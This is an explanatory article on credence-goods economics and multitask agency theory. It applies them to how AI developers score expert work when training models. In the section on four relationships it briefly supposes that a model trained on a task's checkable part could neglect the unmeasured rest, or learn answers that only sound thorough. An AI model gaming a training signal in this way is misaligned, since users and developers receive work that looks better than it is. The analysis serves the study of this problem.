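# Credence goods and multitask agency theory: which expert work can be checked cheaply enough to train AI

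## Why can clients not judge some expert work, and why does that matter for training AI?

A credence good is a service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, so the buyer cannot fully judge it even afterwards. In the textbook case, a car's cooler leaks and a mechanic replaces it. The owner can tell that the leak has stopped, but not whether a new gasket, which costs far less, would have stopped it just as well. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses this example and lists doctors, lawyers, taxi drivers, computer specialists and financial advisors among the sellers who have this advantage over their customers.

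Companies that train AI models face a related problem. One of their main methods is to have a model attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model towards whatever scored well. Scoring is fairly easy when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of software, but a legal opinion or a treatment plan usually has no answer key. Only experts can judge such work, and a company without that expertise has to trust their judgement. Economists have studied both parts of this problem for decades. The theory of credence goods deals with experts whose work clients cannot judge, and multitask agency theory deals with jobs where an employer can measure and reward only part of the work.

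### Search, experience and credence

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can find out how good they are. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives an everyday example of each of his classes. Petrol is an ordinary good because buyers know what it is and where to get it. Clothes are search goods because a buyer has to inspect them but can do so in the shop. Wine is an experience good because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after consuming them, with repair services as the typical example.

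Someone who has tasted two wines knows which one is worth its price. A car owner cannot choose between a new gasket and a new cooler this way, because the right choice depends on a fault that only the mechanic can identify. Dulleck and colleagues also point out that better wine is always worth more to the drinker, whereas a repair beyond what the fault requires adds nothing. A car with a needless new cooler drives exactly like a car with a new gasket, so the owner cannot tell from driving it that the cooler was unnecessary. Chiu and Karni (2020) write in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that customers can typically judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary.

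Clients can find it hard to judge whether an expert did enough, as well as whether the work was needed. In *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, Emons (1997) observes that brake shoes changed too early work just as well as those changed on time. A wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may also start to hurt, so a toothache does not prove that the dentist neglected anything. Grading experts by results can therefore reward needless work and penalize careful work.

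Sellers can exploit the buyer's ignorance in several ways. Undertreatment is doing too little to solve the problem. If the cooler is broken and the mechanic replaces only the gasket, the leak may come back within days. Overtreatment is doing more than the problem needs, as when the mechanic replaces the whole cooler although a new gasket would have fixed the leak. Overcharging is billing for work that nobody did, as when the mechanic replaces the gasket and bills for a cooler. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that under- and overtreatment apply only where one service clearly involves more than another. A financial advisor who recommends the wrong fund has done neither too much nor too little, and they call this mistreatment. Much of the advice and writing that people ask of AI models can probably go wrong in this way.

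Clients sometimes get the diagnosis from one person and the repair from another, but they tend to buy the repair from the person who said it was necessary, because buying the two together is cheaper. Chiu and Karni treat this saving as one of the two basic ingredients of the problem, alongside the seller's superior knowledge. A mechanic who has opened the engine to find the fault can fix it more cheaply than a second mechanic who must open it again. In medicine, a diagnosis may require an invasive procedure, and then a second opinion can cost more than almost any patient would pay.

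Research on credence goods uses the term in two senses, both of which Dulleck and colleagues trace back to Darby and Karni. In the first, which they follow and which the definition at the start of this section uses, buyers do not know what they need but do notice how well off they are afterwards. The second covers qualities that are hard to judge even after purchase, such as whether a farm grew food organically or a fleet caught tuna by dolphin-friendly methods. Those buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it. The same problem arises with AI models. A user who asks for a summary based on a full reading of forty documents may have no practical way to find out whether the model used all forty.

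Whether a service such as legal work is a credence good depends on who is buying it, because some clients can judge work that others cannot. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) note in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that a patient with a medical education might be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary. They add that there may be no credence goods problem for customers who can make the diagnosis themselves.

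### What a client can observe and what a client can prove

Economists call the car owner a principal, who wants work done, and the mechanic an agent, who does the work and knows more about it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the scientific background to that year's economics prize for Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, applies the same terms to a client and a lawyer, a board and a chief executive, or a public authority and its supplier. Karni (2018), in a dictionary entry on fraud, treats the dishonest expert as one of these agents. Karni defines fraud as an agent misrepresenting what he knows to steer the principal into a choice the principal would not have made if properly informed.

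A principal-agent relationship causes trouble only when the two parties' interests conflict and the principal cannot see what the agent does. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) illustrates this with car insurance. If all drivers were equally careful whether or not they bore the cost of an accident, insurers could safely cover every loss. If some drivers were less careful but the insurer could see every careless act, it could cover the true accidents and refuse the rest.

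In the simplest version of the theory, the principal receives a benefit of b(*a*) + ε, where *a* is the agent's action, b(*a*) is what that action contributes, and ε is luck. The principal sees only the total. For example, a board can see the share price but not how much of it is due to the chief executive, and may have to base the executive's pay on it anyway. A car owner cannot see the mechanic's action either, and also does not know which repair the fault called for. The car can run after either the right repair or an excessive one, so the owner cannot tell from a running car which one the mechanic did.

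A principal may also know something but be unable to prove it to a third party such as a court. Dulleck and Kerschbamer allow that a customer might be unable to verify even whether a repair fixed the problem, though the customer can observe it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences likewise notes that a principal might watch an agent's conduct directly and still be unable to prove it to a judge. This matters because an enforceable contract can tie payment only to facts that an outsider can confirm. The Academy gives the example of a company that hires a researcher to develop a new technology. Nobody can specify the invention in advance, and afterwards it may be impossible to prove its quality or its effect on the company's profit, so a contract that pays for a good invention may be worth very little.

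Clients can collect some proof themselves. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the common advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The old part is evidence that a replacement took place, which makes it hard to charge for one that did not. An owner who can recognise a worn component can also tell whether the replacement was necessary. The ordinary owner gains only input verifiability, which means being able to see which service the expert performed, but not whether it was needed. The credence goods literature calls this "verifiability", and its formal models depend largely on whether clients have it.

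### How scores train a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. The model usually attempts the task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Each attempt gets a numerical score. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical settings that determine its output, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. The process repeats with the adjusted model. A verdict or score used in this way is called a training signal.

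In one common variant, the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average for the same task. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times, scoring 1 for each of two successes and 0 for each of six failures. The average is 0.25, so the algorithm pushes the model towards each success with a weight of 0.75 and away from each failure with a weight of 0.25. If all eight attempts score the same, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Scores are useful to the extent that they separate better attempts from worse ones, so a scorer who finds every answer equally convincing contributes nothing to training.

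The scores can come from an automatic check of the result. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, a test suite runs the model's code, or a program compares a final answer with a known one. AI researchers call this a verifiable reward. The term is easy to confuse with the economists' "input verifiability", which means that the client can verify what the expert did, though not necessarily whether the client needed it. A verifiable reward depends on the result and usually not on how the model got there. Automatic checks are fast and give the same score each time, but they measure only part of what makes work valuable. For example, a program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. A check's coverage is the share of the work's value that it measures.

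A human expert can notice much more. A lawyer reading a draft contract notices the missing clause, the bad advice and the sentence that will annoy the other side. But experts are slow, and competent ones disagree, in some fields far more than in others (the extent of this disagreement is called contestability). The lawyer may also see at once that the draft is weak, but the developer receives only a grade and has to decide how far to rely on it without being a lawyer. Developers often train a second model to predict human grades, which produces more scores but adds no new human judgement.

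A model that grades outputs against a rubric, or list of criteria, falls between the two. For a medical answer, an expert might write that the response should ask about current medication and tell the patient to seek urgent care if a certain symptom appears. The expert writes the list once, and a grading model can then apply it to any number of answers. The model does not grade anything the expert left off the list, and it may also misread an answer or a criterion.

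Training requires a very large number of scores, for three reasons. A pass or fail gives one bit of information about an attempt that may run to thousands of words, and it does not identify which step went right or wrong. Scores also become less informative as the model changes, because its new attempts differ from the ones that were scored. Finally, the developer wants the model to do well on tasks outside the training set, so the training set must include a wide range of tasks.

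For illustration, a training run with 5,000 tasks, sixteen attempts at each, and ten passes through the whole set would need 800,000 scores. A program that takes one second per check would finish in about 222 hours on one machine, or a little over two hours on a hundred. A lawyer who takes fifteen minutes per attempt would need 200,000 hours, or roughly a hundred working years. Reliability matters as much as speed. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many scores, but consistent mistakes push the model in the wrong direction, because the algorithm moves it towards whatever the scorer rewards.

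### Four relationships

The two economic theories originally described relationships between clients and experts, such as a patient and a surgeon or a car owner and a garage. The expert knows what the client needs, each has their own interests, and the client pays the expert. Training and using an AI model involves three more relationships that resemble this one, but each differs from it in some way.

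When an AI developer hires a physician to grade a model's medical answers, the developer is the client and the grade is the service. The grade may itself be a credence good, because a developer who cannot judge the medical answer cannot readily judge the grade either. A physician who checked every dosage may return the same seven out of ten as one who skimmed for two minutes. There is often no patient outcome to check the grade against, since nobody treats a patient on the basis of a training exercise. The standard theory also needs some adjusting for grading, where most of the job is the hidden effort an expert puts into a diagnosis. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately set that effort aside as a problem less specific to credence goods markets.

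When a developer trains a model, the developer is again the principal, the model does the work, and the score plays roughly the role of pay. Multitask agency theory fits naturally here. The Nobel Prize page illustrates it with teachers who might spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking if their salaries depend on test scores. A model trained on the checkable part of a task could conceivably neglect the rest in a similar way. But a model is not paid and cannot resign, and it is an open question whether it has interests that conflict with the developer's in the sense the theory requires.

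The last relationship, between the user and the model, is the most like the garage. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash gets the diagnosis and the advice from the same source. They often cannot tell whether the advice was right even after the rash has gone, since many rashes go away by themselves. A dermatologist could judge the same reply in a few seconds. The user also never meets the physician whose grades helped to shape the reply. If that physician favoured answers that only sounded thorough, the user is poorly placed to notice before acting on the advice.

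## When do clients who cannot judge quality still get honest service?

Clients can rely on an expert they cannot check if the expert has nothing to gain by cheating them. In 2006, Dulleck and Kerschbamer worked out when market prices alone remove the incentive to cheat. Economists had already built many models of dishonest experts, often with conflicting results. Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that dropping different assumptions from one simple model produces most of those results.

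In the model, every client has either a small problem or a big one. Clients know that the chance of a big problem is *h*, but not which problem they have. The expert can offer a cheap treatment, which costs *c*₁ to provide and cures only the small problem, or an expensive one, which costs *c*₂ and cures both. A cure is worth *v* to the client. Clients stay uncured only if they have a big problem and get the cheap treatment, and only these clients find out afterwards what was wrong.

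Experts first post a price for each treatment, *p*₁ and *p*₂. Clients compare the prices and choose an expert or stay away. The expert then makes a diagnosis, which is always correct but which nobody else sees. The expert recommends a treatment, carries one out and sends a bill. Because the prices are posted first, clients can use them to work out what the expert will be tempted to do.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that this market serves every client efficiently and without fraud if three conditions hold:

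- Clients are alike, with the same *h* and the same *v*.
- Client and expert both go ahead after the diagnosis, at the posted price.
- The client has input verifiability, outcome liability, or both. Outcome liability means that the expert must solve the problem or bear the consequence (the literature just says "liability").

Input verifiability prevents only overcharging, and outcome liability prevents only undertreatment. An expert who can either overtreat or overcharge would rather overcharge, because billing for a new engine is more profitable without fitting one. Overtreatment is therefore a danger mainly when clients can see what the expert did. Prices have to deter whatever fraud these institutions don't prevent.

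### A worked market

Experiments on credence goods often use the same set of numbers. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, derive how selfish experts and well-informed clients should behave under these numbers. Four experts compete for four clients. A cure is worth 10, a client has the big problem with probability 0.5, and the treatments cost 2 and 6. A client who stays out of the market gets 1.6, an expert without clients gets nothing, and prices are whole numbers. The right treatment costs 4 on average, so honest service creates a gain of 6 per client.

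| Institution | Fraud still possible | Price of cheap treatment | Price of expensive treatment | Client's average gain | Expert's average gain per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three kinds | Irrelevant | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Input verifiability | Under- and overtreatment | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Outcome liability | Overtreatment and overcharging | Irrelevant | 5 | 5 | 1 |

With neither institution, an expert earns most by giving every client the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. Clients expect this. Half of them will be cured, which is worth 5 per client on average, and all of them will pay *p*₂, so each expects to gain 5 − *p*₂. They come only if that gain is at least 1.6, so the highest whole-number price they accept is 3. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2, so 3 is also the lowest whole-number price that leaves a profit. Clients with the big problem pay 3 and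 stay uncured. The market creates a gain of 3 per client, half of what honest service would create.

The market can also disappear. If a cure were worth 9, clients would expect to gain 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 and stay at home, even though honest service would produce a gain of 5. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare this with George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones will not pay enough for the good ones.

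With input verifiability, the expert has to bill for the treatment actually given, and will give whichever one has the larger markup, or price minus cost. Clients can therefore read the expert's intentions from the price list:

- If the expensive treatment has the larger markup, everyone gets it. The lowest profitable price is 7, and the client gains 10 − 7 = 3.
- If the cheap treatment has the larger markup, everyone gets that. The lowest profitable price is 3, and the client gains 5 − 3 = 2.
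- If the markups are equal, the expert has no reason to give the wrong treatment. The lowest profitable prices are 3 and 7, the client pays 5 on average and is always cured, and the gain is 10 − 5 = 5.

Clients choose the equal markups, and an expert who posts anything else loses them.

Under outcome liability, the expert has to cure everyone but can bill for either treatment. Clients assume they will pay the higher price, *p*₂, and expect to gain 10 − *p*₂. The expert uses the cheap treatment whenever it is enough, because the expensive one costs 4 more and adds nothing to the bill. Costs therefore average 4, and competition brings the price down to 5. The expert makes 3 on a client with a small problem and loses 1 on a client with a big one.

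Erlei and Meub count this as constant overcharging, since experts bill clients with small problems for the expensive treatment. The overcharging does no harm here, because clients foresee it when they choose an expert. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's version, experts post the same price for both treatments.

If clients have both protections, the only remaining risk is overtreatment. Experts have no incentive to overtreat as long as the markup on the expensive treatment is no larger than the markup on the cheap one. Prices of 3 and 7, 4 and 6, or 5 and 5 would all work, and the client would pay 5 on average in each case.

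### How far equal markups can be trusted

Equal markups, *p*₁ − *c*₁ = *p*₂ − *c*₂, keep the expert honest because the profit is the same whatever the diagnosis. If the markups differ even slightly, the expert gives every client the more profitable treatment. If the price of the expensive treatment rose from 7 to 8, everyone would get it, including the half of clients who needed only the cheap one. Treating each of them would cost 4 more than necessary, an average loss of 2 per client. If the price fell to 6, everyone would get the cheap treatment, and half the clients would miss a cure worth 10 to save a cost of 4, an average loss of 3 per client.

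An expert who earns the same markup on every treatment has no financial reason to choose the right one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer must therefore assume that experts give the right treatment when the choice doesn't affect their income, and that everyone knows this. Without this assumption, clients might believe that an expert with equal markups mistreats people anyway, and the expert's financial incentives would not contradict that belief. Dulleck and Kerschbamer defend the assumption by noting that a slight feeling of guilt would have the same effect.

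Some real prices look like equal markups. Many garages set a standard time for each job and charge the same hourly rate for all of them, and travel agents earn similar amounts on different bookings. Still, Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that their result conflicts with common experience. Many drivers suspect that a garage would sell them a new engine when a new fuse would do, even if they could see the engine and could refuse to pay unless the car ran. A garage with time to spare would be tempted to do this unless it earned as much on the fuse as on the engine, and such a markup on a fuse would outrage customers. A fully booked garage needs only to earn the same per hour on both, which customers would accept much more easily, so Dulleck and Kerschbamer advise picking an expert with a long queue.

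Honest service may still not be a good deal for clients. An expert without competitors would also charge the same markup on every treatment, because clients pay more for treatment they can trust, but would keep the whole gain. In the example market, if staying away were worth nothing to clients, this expert could charge 8 and 12, which average 10, the full value of a cure. These prices work only if clients commit to treatment beforehand, because a client who hears that the cure will cost 12 would otherwise walk away. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe later work by Fong and colleagues in which clients are free to refuse. The expert then has to keep each price below what that treatment is worth to the client, and for some costs and probabilities earns most by over- or undertreating. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, found that forcing an expert to report diagnoses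 truthfully more often also generally does not benefit the client, as long as the expert sets the prices.

The condition that clients are alike also matters mainly when an expert has market power. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that such an expert sells honest diagnosis at a high price to clients who probably have a small problem. Clients who probably have a big problem get the expensive treatment at a low price, without a real diagnosis. Offering these high-risk clients honest service for less would be unprofitable, because the low-risk clients would switch to it. Competition between experts removes this problem.

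### When diagnosis takes effort or skill

So far the diagnosis has cost the expert nothing. Suppose instead it costs 0.5 in time and effort, and clients cannot see whether the expert made a diagnosis. At prices of 3 and 7, an expert who diagnoses properly earns 0.5, while one who guesses earns 1. Equal markups therefore no longer give the expert a reason to make the effort, as Bester and Dahm (2018) point out in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis and Subjective Evaluation*. Diagnosis is still well worth having, because it creates a gain of 5.5 per client. Without it, the best policy is to give everyone the expensive treatment, which creates a gain of 10 − 6 = 4.

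Competition can make the problem worse. *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) studies experts who offer competing contracts to clients who can collect several opinions. It finds a tension between price competition and effort, which leaves the market worse off than it could be even when effort is unobservable. Limiting price competition through price controls improves the outcome. The result depends on the assumption that contracts cannot tie payment to success. Otherwise, as *Experts vs. discounters* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2007) points out, a suitable mix of fees, prices and warranty payments would easily solve the problem.

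Their own paper shows that effort can be hard to pay for even when a warranty is possible, because clients can take the advice and buy elsewhere. Competing experts who want clients to believe their diagnosis end up offering it free, selling the expensive product at cost, and recovering the cost of diagnosis through a markup on the cheap product. If diagnosis costs 0.5 and half the clients need the cheap product, the markup has to be 1, which raises the price from 2 to 3. A discounter who offers no advice can still charge 2. If switching shops costs less than 1, every client who is told that the cheap product is enough will buy it from the discounter, and the expert never recovers the cost of diagnosis. Under some conditions, experts respond by diagnosing only some of the time and otherwise recommending the cheap product blindly. Clients then cannot fully trust the advice, so they stay with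 the expert to be protected if the product fails.

Some experts also make mistakes however hard they try. *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) studies a single expert who is either always right or right only with probability *q*, and clients who do not know which. It assumes input verifiability but no outcome liability. Using the numbers from the worked market, following the less able expert's diagnoses creates a gain of 1 + 5*q* per client, while giving everyone the expensive treatment creates a gain of 4. An expert who is right less than 60% of the time should therefore ignore the diagnosis and give everyone the expensive treatment.

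The model always has an efficient outcome if experts who earn the same markup on every treatment do what is best for the client. If they follow their diagnosis instead, perhaps because they may have to justify it in court, less able experts can rely too much on their diagnoses. The model can also have a bad outcome in which every expert, however able, gives every client the expensive treatment. A skilled expert who tried to charge more for honest diagnosis would fail, because clients would assume that anyone charging the higher price was unskilled.

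In the worked example, this can happen when the less able expert is right 55% of the time. Raising the chance of meeting a skilled expert would then change nothing, nor would improving the less able one to 58%, but improving them to well over 60% would rule out the bad outcome. Liu and colleagues suggest better education or AI-supported tools to achieve a large enough improvement. They also find that certifying experts' ability never makes the outcome less efficient, and that even small fines for insufficient treatment can help if failure is provable.

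### Second opinions and separate diagnosis

A second opinion should make it riskier for an expert to exaggerate. In *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, Wolinsky (1993) showed that clients' search for other opinions can discipline experts, and can also lead them to specialize in different levels of service. In a version of the worked market where experts are liable for the outcome and clients cannot see which treatment they got, everyone charges 5 until one expert starts offering only small repairs, at 3. A client who goes there first pays 3 if the problem is small and otherwise pays 5 elsewhere. The average bill falls from 5 to 4, but half the clients need a second visit, so going to this expert first is worthwhile if a visit costs less than 2.

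The remaining experts see only big problems, lose 1 on each, and have to raise their price to 7. The average bill returns to 5, but half the clients pay for two diagnoses. Nobody cheats, because a specialist in small repairs who exaggerated a problem would only lose the client. Wolinsky's example, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer report it, is the backyard garage that does minor repairs and leaves the rest to certified dealers. If clients could see which treatment they got, cheap treatments would already sell close to cost, and a specialist would have no margin to undercut anyone.

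Second opinions do not eliminate fraud if experts cannot set prices freely. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe an outcome in which experts exaggerate some small problems and clients reject some expensive recommendations. An expert who recommends the cheap treatment earns a small but certain profit, while one who exaggerates earns more if the client stays. Opinions may also conflict because one expert made a mistake. Baumann and Rasch (2023), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, allow for such mistakes and find that other changes in the market may offset the benefit of diagnosing small problems more accurately.

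A more direct remedy is to get the diagnosis from someone who does not sell the treatment. Darby and Karni proposed this in 1973. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer consider it promising for prescribing and selling drugs, but less so for surgery or car repair, where one person can do both jobs more cheaply than two. The remedy also fails if the two experts collude.

Separating diagnosis from treatment can even solve the problem of hidden effort. In Bester and Dahm's model, only the client knows whether the cheap treatment worked. If delay doesn't hurt the client, a single expert can charge a fixed price and provide the expensive treatment free whenever the client reports a failure. The expert then bears the cost of every mistake and has good reason to diagnose carefully. If delay does hurt the client, this no longer works in the cases where diagnosis is worthwhile, but using one expert to diagnose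 and another to treat can still achieve the best outcome. Suppose the client pays 5 for the cheap treatment whatever happens. The diagnostician gets 2 of this if the client reports success and nothing if the client reports failure, and the treating expert gets the rest. The client has no reason to lie because the total is the same either way, while the diagnostician loses money by being wrong. However, the treating expert gains from a reported failure, so the arrangement presumably also depends on that expert not botching the work or bribing the client.

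### Experts who care about more than money

These predictions mostly assume that experts care only about their own income. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review work by Kerschbamer and colleagues (2017) in which some experts are kind, envious or spiteful. The prediction for a market with neither institution still holds with spiteful experts but fails with kind ones, because a kind expert may cure a big problem at a loss, so clients can get better service than the theory predicts.

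The equal-markup result holds for kind experts but not for hostile ones. At prices of 3 and 7, an expert earns 1 from a client with a small problem whichever treatment the client gets. The client ends up with 7 after the cheap treatment and 3 after the expensive one. An expert who resents ending up with so much less than the client can narrow the gap by overtreating, without earning any less. Because equal markups remove the financial motive to cheat, even a weak motive of another kind can determine which treatment the client gets.

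Outcome liability works with all of these experts. It makes undertreatment impossible, and at a single price of 5, overtreating a small problem costs the expert 4 and leaves the client no better or worse off, so neither a kind nor a spiteful expert has a reason to do it. But liability is hard to enforce. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a poor repair may hold for months, that many illnesses have no reliable cure, and that a patient can falsely claim to be still in pain.

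Having some honest experts in a market does not always help clients. The model by Fong and colleagues assumes that clients can verify which treatment they received and are free to refuse a recommendation. In this model, the presence of honest experts makes clients more willing to accept any recommendation. Dishonest experts can then charge more for unnecessary treatments, and cheating is profitable in a wider range of cases than if every expert were selfish.

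## What happens to unmeasured work when measured work is rewarded?

The experts in the credence goods models mostly make one choice, which treatment to give. Most jobs involve several tasks, and an employer can usually measure some better than others. Paying for the measured tasks then changes how much effort workers put into the rest.

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) updates a 1975 essay that described this problem without mathematics. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward professors almost entirely for research, partly because publications are easier to document. An insurance company tried to measure how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!", because patients who got too little complained, while those who got too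 much usually kept quiet.

One of Kerr's cases also involves experts whose judgement is hard to check. In Broward County, Florida, courts appointed psychiatrists to decide whether elderly or disabled people could manage their own affairs. A psychiatrist earned $325 for finding someone incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. The examination was the same, so in credence goods terms a finding of incapacity had a much higher markup. Of the 598 cases that began and ended in 1993, 570 ended in a ruling of incapacity. These figures do not show how much the fees mattered, because many of these people may well have been incapacitated and there is no comparison with a county that paid a flat fee.

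Kerr blames such failures largely on managers' fondness for simple numerical standards and on some parts of a job being more visible than others. Economists had trouble expressing this idea at the time. In their standard model, the agent produces a single output and chooses only how hard to work. Gibbons (2001) admits in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* that this model "cannot even express Kerr's title", because it treats everything the principal cares about as one easily measured quantity.

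### The model

The model that filled this gap comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. It allows any number of tasks and measures, but two tasks are enough to show how it works. Suppose a factory worker makes parts and also looks after the machine that makes them. The employer can count the parts but cannot tell how well the worker treats the machine. The model has these elements:

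- *t*₁ is the worker's effort on parts and *t*₂ is the effort on the machine.
- B(*t*₁, *t*₂) is what these efforts are worth to the employer.
- C(*t*₁, *t*₂) is what they cost the worker in time and strain, expressed in money.
- *x* = *t*₁ + ε is the measured performance, where ε is a random error with an average of zero and a variance of *s*².
- The worker's pay is *a*₁*x* + β, where *a*₁ is the pay rate for measured performance and β is a fixed amount.

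Random errors make the worker's pay uncertain. For a worker with risk aversion *r*, this uncertainty is as bad as losing ½·*r*·*a*₁²·*s*². The fixed amount β only divides the gains between the two sides, so the best contract maximizes the total gain, B − C − ½·*r*·*a*₁²·*s*². The employer cannot choose the efforts directly, because the worker will choose whatever suits them best at the going pay rate.

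In earlier work, Holmstrom and Milgrom had justified the assumption that pay rises in a straight line with performance. They showed that this is the best arrangement if the worker adjusts effort continuously and can see the results so far. Gibbons considers the assumptions behind that proof quite strong, but draws the practical lesson that a constant rate gives a worker the same incentive every day, while a bonus for reaching a quota gives no reason to continue once the quota is met.

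The worker raises *t*₁ until the pay for a little more effort on parts only just makes up for the burden of that effort. Looking after the machine earns nothing, so the worker does it only as long as it is no burden. This willingness to do some unpaid work hardly matters in models with one task, but it is essential here, because paying for parts can make workers neglect the machine only if they would otherwise have looked after it without extra pay.

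Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, as long as the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best pay rate satisfies

*a*₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + *r*·*s*²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of slightly more effort on parts and on the machine, respectively. C₁₁ is the rate at which extra effort on parts becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₂₂ is the same rate for the machine. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task adds to the burden of extra effort on the other. The tasks are substitutes if C₁₂ is positive, perhaps because both use up the same hours, and complements if it is negative, meaning effort on one makes the other easier.

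The numerator is what the employer gains from one more unit of effort on parts. That unit is worth B₁, but it also reduces effort on the machine by C₁₂/C₂₂ units, each worth B₂. The denominator lowers the rate to allow for risk. It equals 1 if the worker does not mind risk or if the count of parts is exact. Otherwise it grows with *r*, *s*² and the last bracket, which is larger when effort responds less to pay. Paying a high rate then exposes the worker to a lot of risk for little extra effort.

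### A worked example

Suppose a unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer on either task, and *r*·*s*² is 0.5. Let the worker's cost be

C = ½(*t*₁² + *t*₂²) + 0.5·*t*₁*t*₂ − *t*₁ − *t*₂

The middle term makes the tasks substitutes, and the last two make the worker willing to do some of each without extra pay. C₁₁ and C₂₂ both equal 1, and C₁₂ equals 0.5. On a fixed wage, the worker puts 0.67 units of effort into each task.

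The formula gives a best pay rate of (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5 × 0.75), or about 0.36. At this rate, effort on parts rises from 0.67 to 1.15, while effort on the machine falls from 0.67 to 0.42. The total gain, after subtracting the worker's costs and the burden of risk, rises from 2.00 to 2.12. The employer accepts some neglect of the machine because the extra parts are worth more.

An employer who forgot about the machine would leave out the second term at the top of the formula and set a rate of 0.73. Effort on the machine would fall to 0.18, and the total gain would be 2.00, the same as with a fixed wage. At a rate of 1, which pays the worker the full value of the parts, the worker would put no effort into the machine and the total gain would fall to 1.75.

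Now suppose that looking after the machine is worth 2 per unit of effort. Each extra unit of effort on parts takes half a unit away from the machine, so the employer gains 1 from the parts and loses 1 on the machine. The best pay rate is therefore zero. If the machine mattered even more, the formula would give a negative rate, which amounts to fining the worker for making parts. A worker can easily avoid the fine by making fewer parts or hiding some, so Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best rate in such cases is zero, even if the employer can count the parts perfectly.

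Incentives are weak here mainly because the count of parts leaves out work on the machine, and only partly because of risk. With the original values and a worker who does not mind risk, the best rate is 0.5, still only half of what the parts are worth. An exact count of the parts would lead the employer to pay this same rate. Because it is higher than the original rate, effort on the machine would fall further, from 0.42 to 0.33. The total gain would rise slightly, to 2.17, compared with 2.67 if both tasks were measured exactly.

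Prendergast (2000), in *The Tenuous Tradeoff Between Risk and Incentives*, argues that employers often tie pay more closely to results when those results are more uncertain, which is the opposite of what the formula recommends. A firm in a settled environment knows what its workers should be doing, so it can assign tasks and watch. When conditions are uncertain, it has to leave more decisions to the workers, and it pays them by results so that they decide in the firm's interest.

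The effect on unmeasured work reverses if the tasks are complements. For example, keeping the machine in good order may make it easier to produce parts, and producing many parts may help the worker get to know the machine. With C₁₂ at −0.5 and everything else as before, the best rate is 1.5/1.375, or about 1.09. This is more than the parts alone are worth, because paying for parts now also improves care of the machine.

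| Relationship between the tasks | Best pay rate | Effort on parts | Effort on the machine | Effort on the machine at a fixed wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.36 | 1.15 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Substitutes, machine care worth 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Substitutes, worker does not mind risk | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Unrelated (C₁₂ = 0) | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complements | 1.09 | 3.45 | 2.73 | 2.00 |

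The effect on unmeasured work depends on whether it competes with measured work for the worker's effort. Tasks can be substitutes in this sense even when the product needs both, as when a writer has one afternoon to check facts and improve the style. An employer cannot tell from the theory whether the tasks in a particular job compete, and economists have studied the question in schools, factories and nursing homes.

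Pay for measured work might also help unmeasured work in a way the model leaves out. In *A New Approach to Multitask Agency Problems*, Klein (2012) describes a suggestion by Omar Al-Ubaydli, Steffen Andersen, Uri Gneezy and John List that workers take piece rates as a sign that the employer is good at monitoring in general, which can make them try harder even at hard-to-measure tasks. This presumably works best on workers who don't yet know how closely the employer is watching.

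### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom get stronger results by assuming that the worker cares only about total effort, not how it is divided. They apply this to a homeowner who hires a builder. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worth nothing without some of these. A builder who is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed fee has no reason to refuse whatever mix of speed and care the owner asks for.

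Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed more rewarding than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends every hour on speed and the job becomes worthless. A fixed fee is therefore best even if the builder does not mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward punctuality, although delays are common and very disruptive. Contracts often do reward it in commercial construction, where buyers find it easier to specify and check quality. Another possible explanation, they acknowledge, is that homeowners change their plans so often that any deadline would lapse.

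The fixed fee is as fragile as equal markups in the credence goods model, because under either one, even a slight preference could change how the expert does the work. For example, a builder who slightly prefers to finish early could disappoint the owner.

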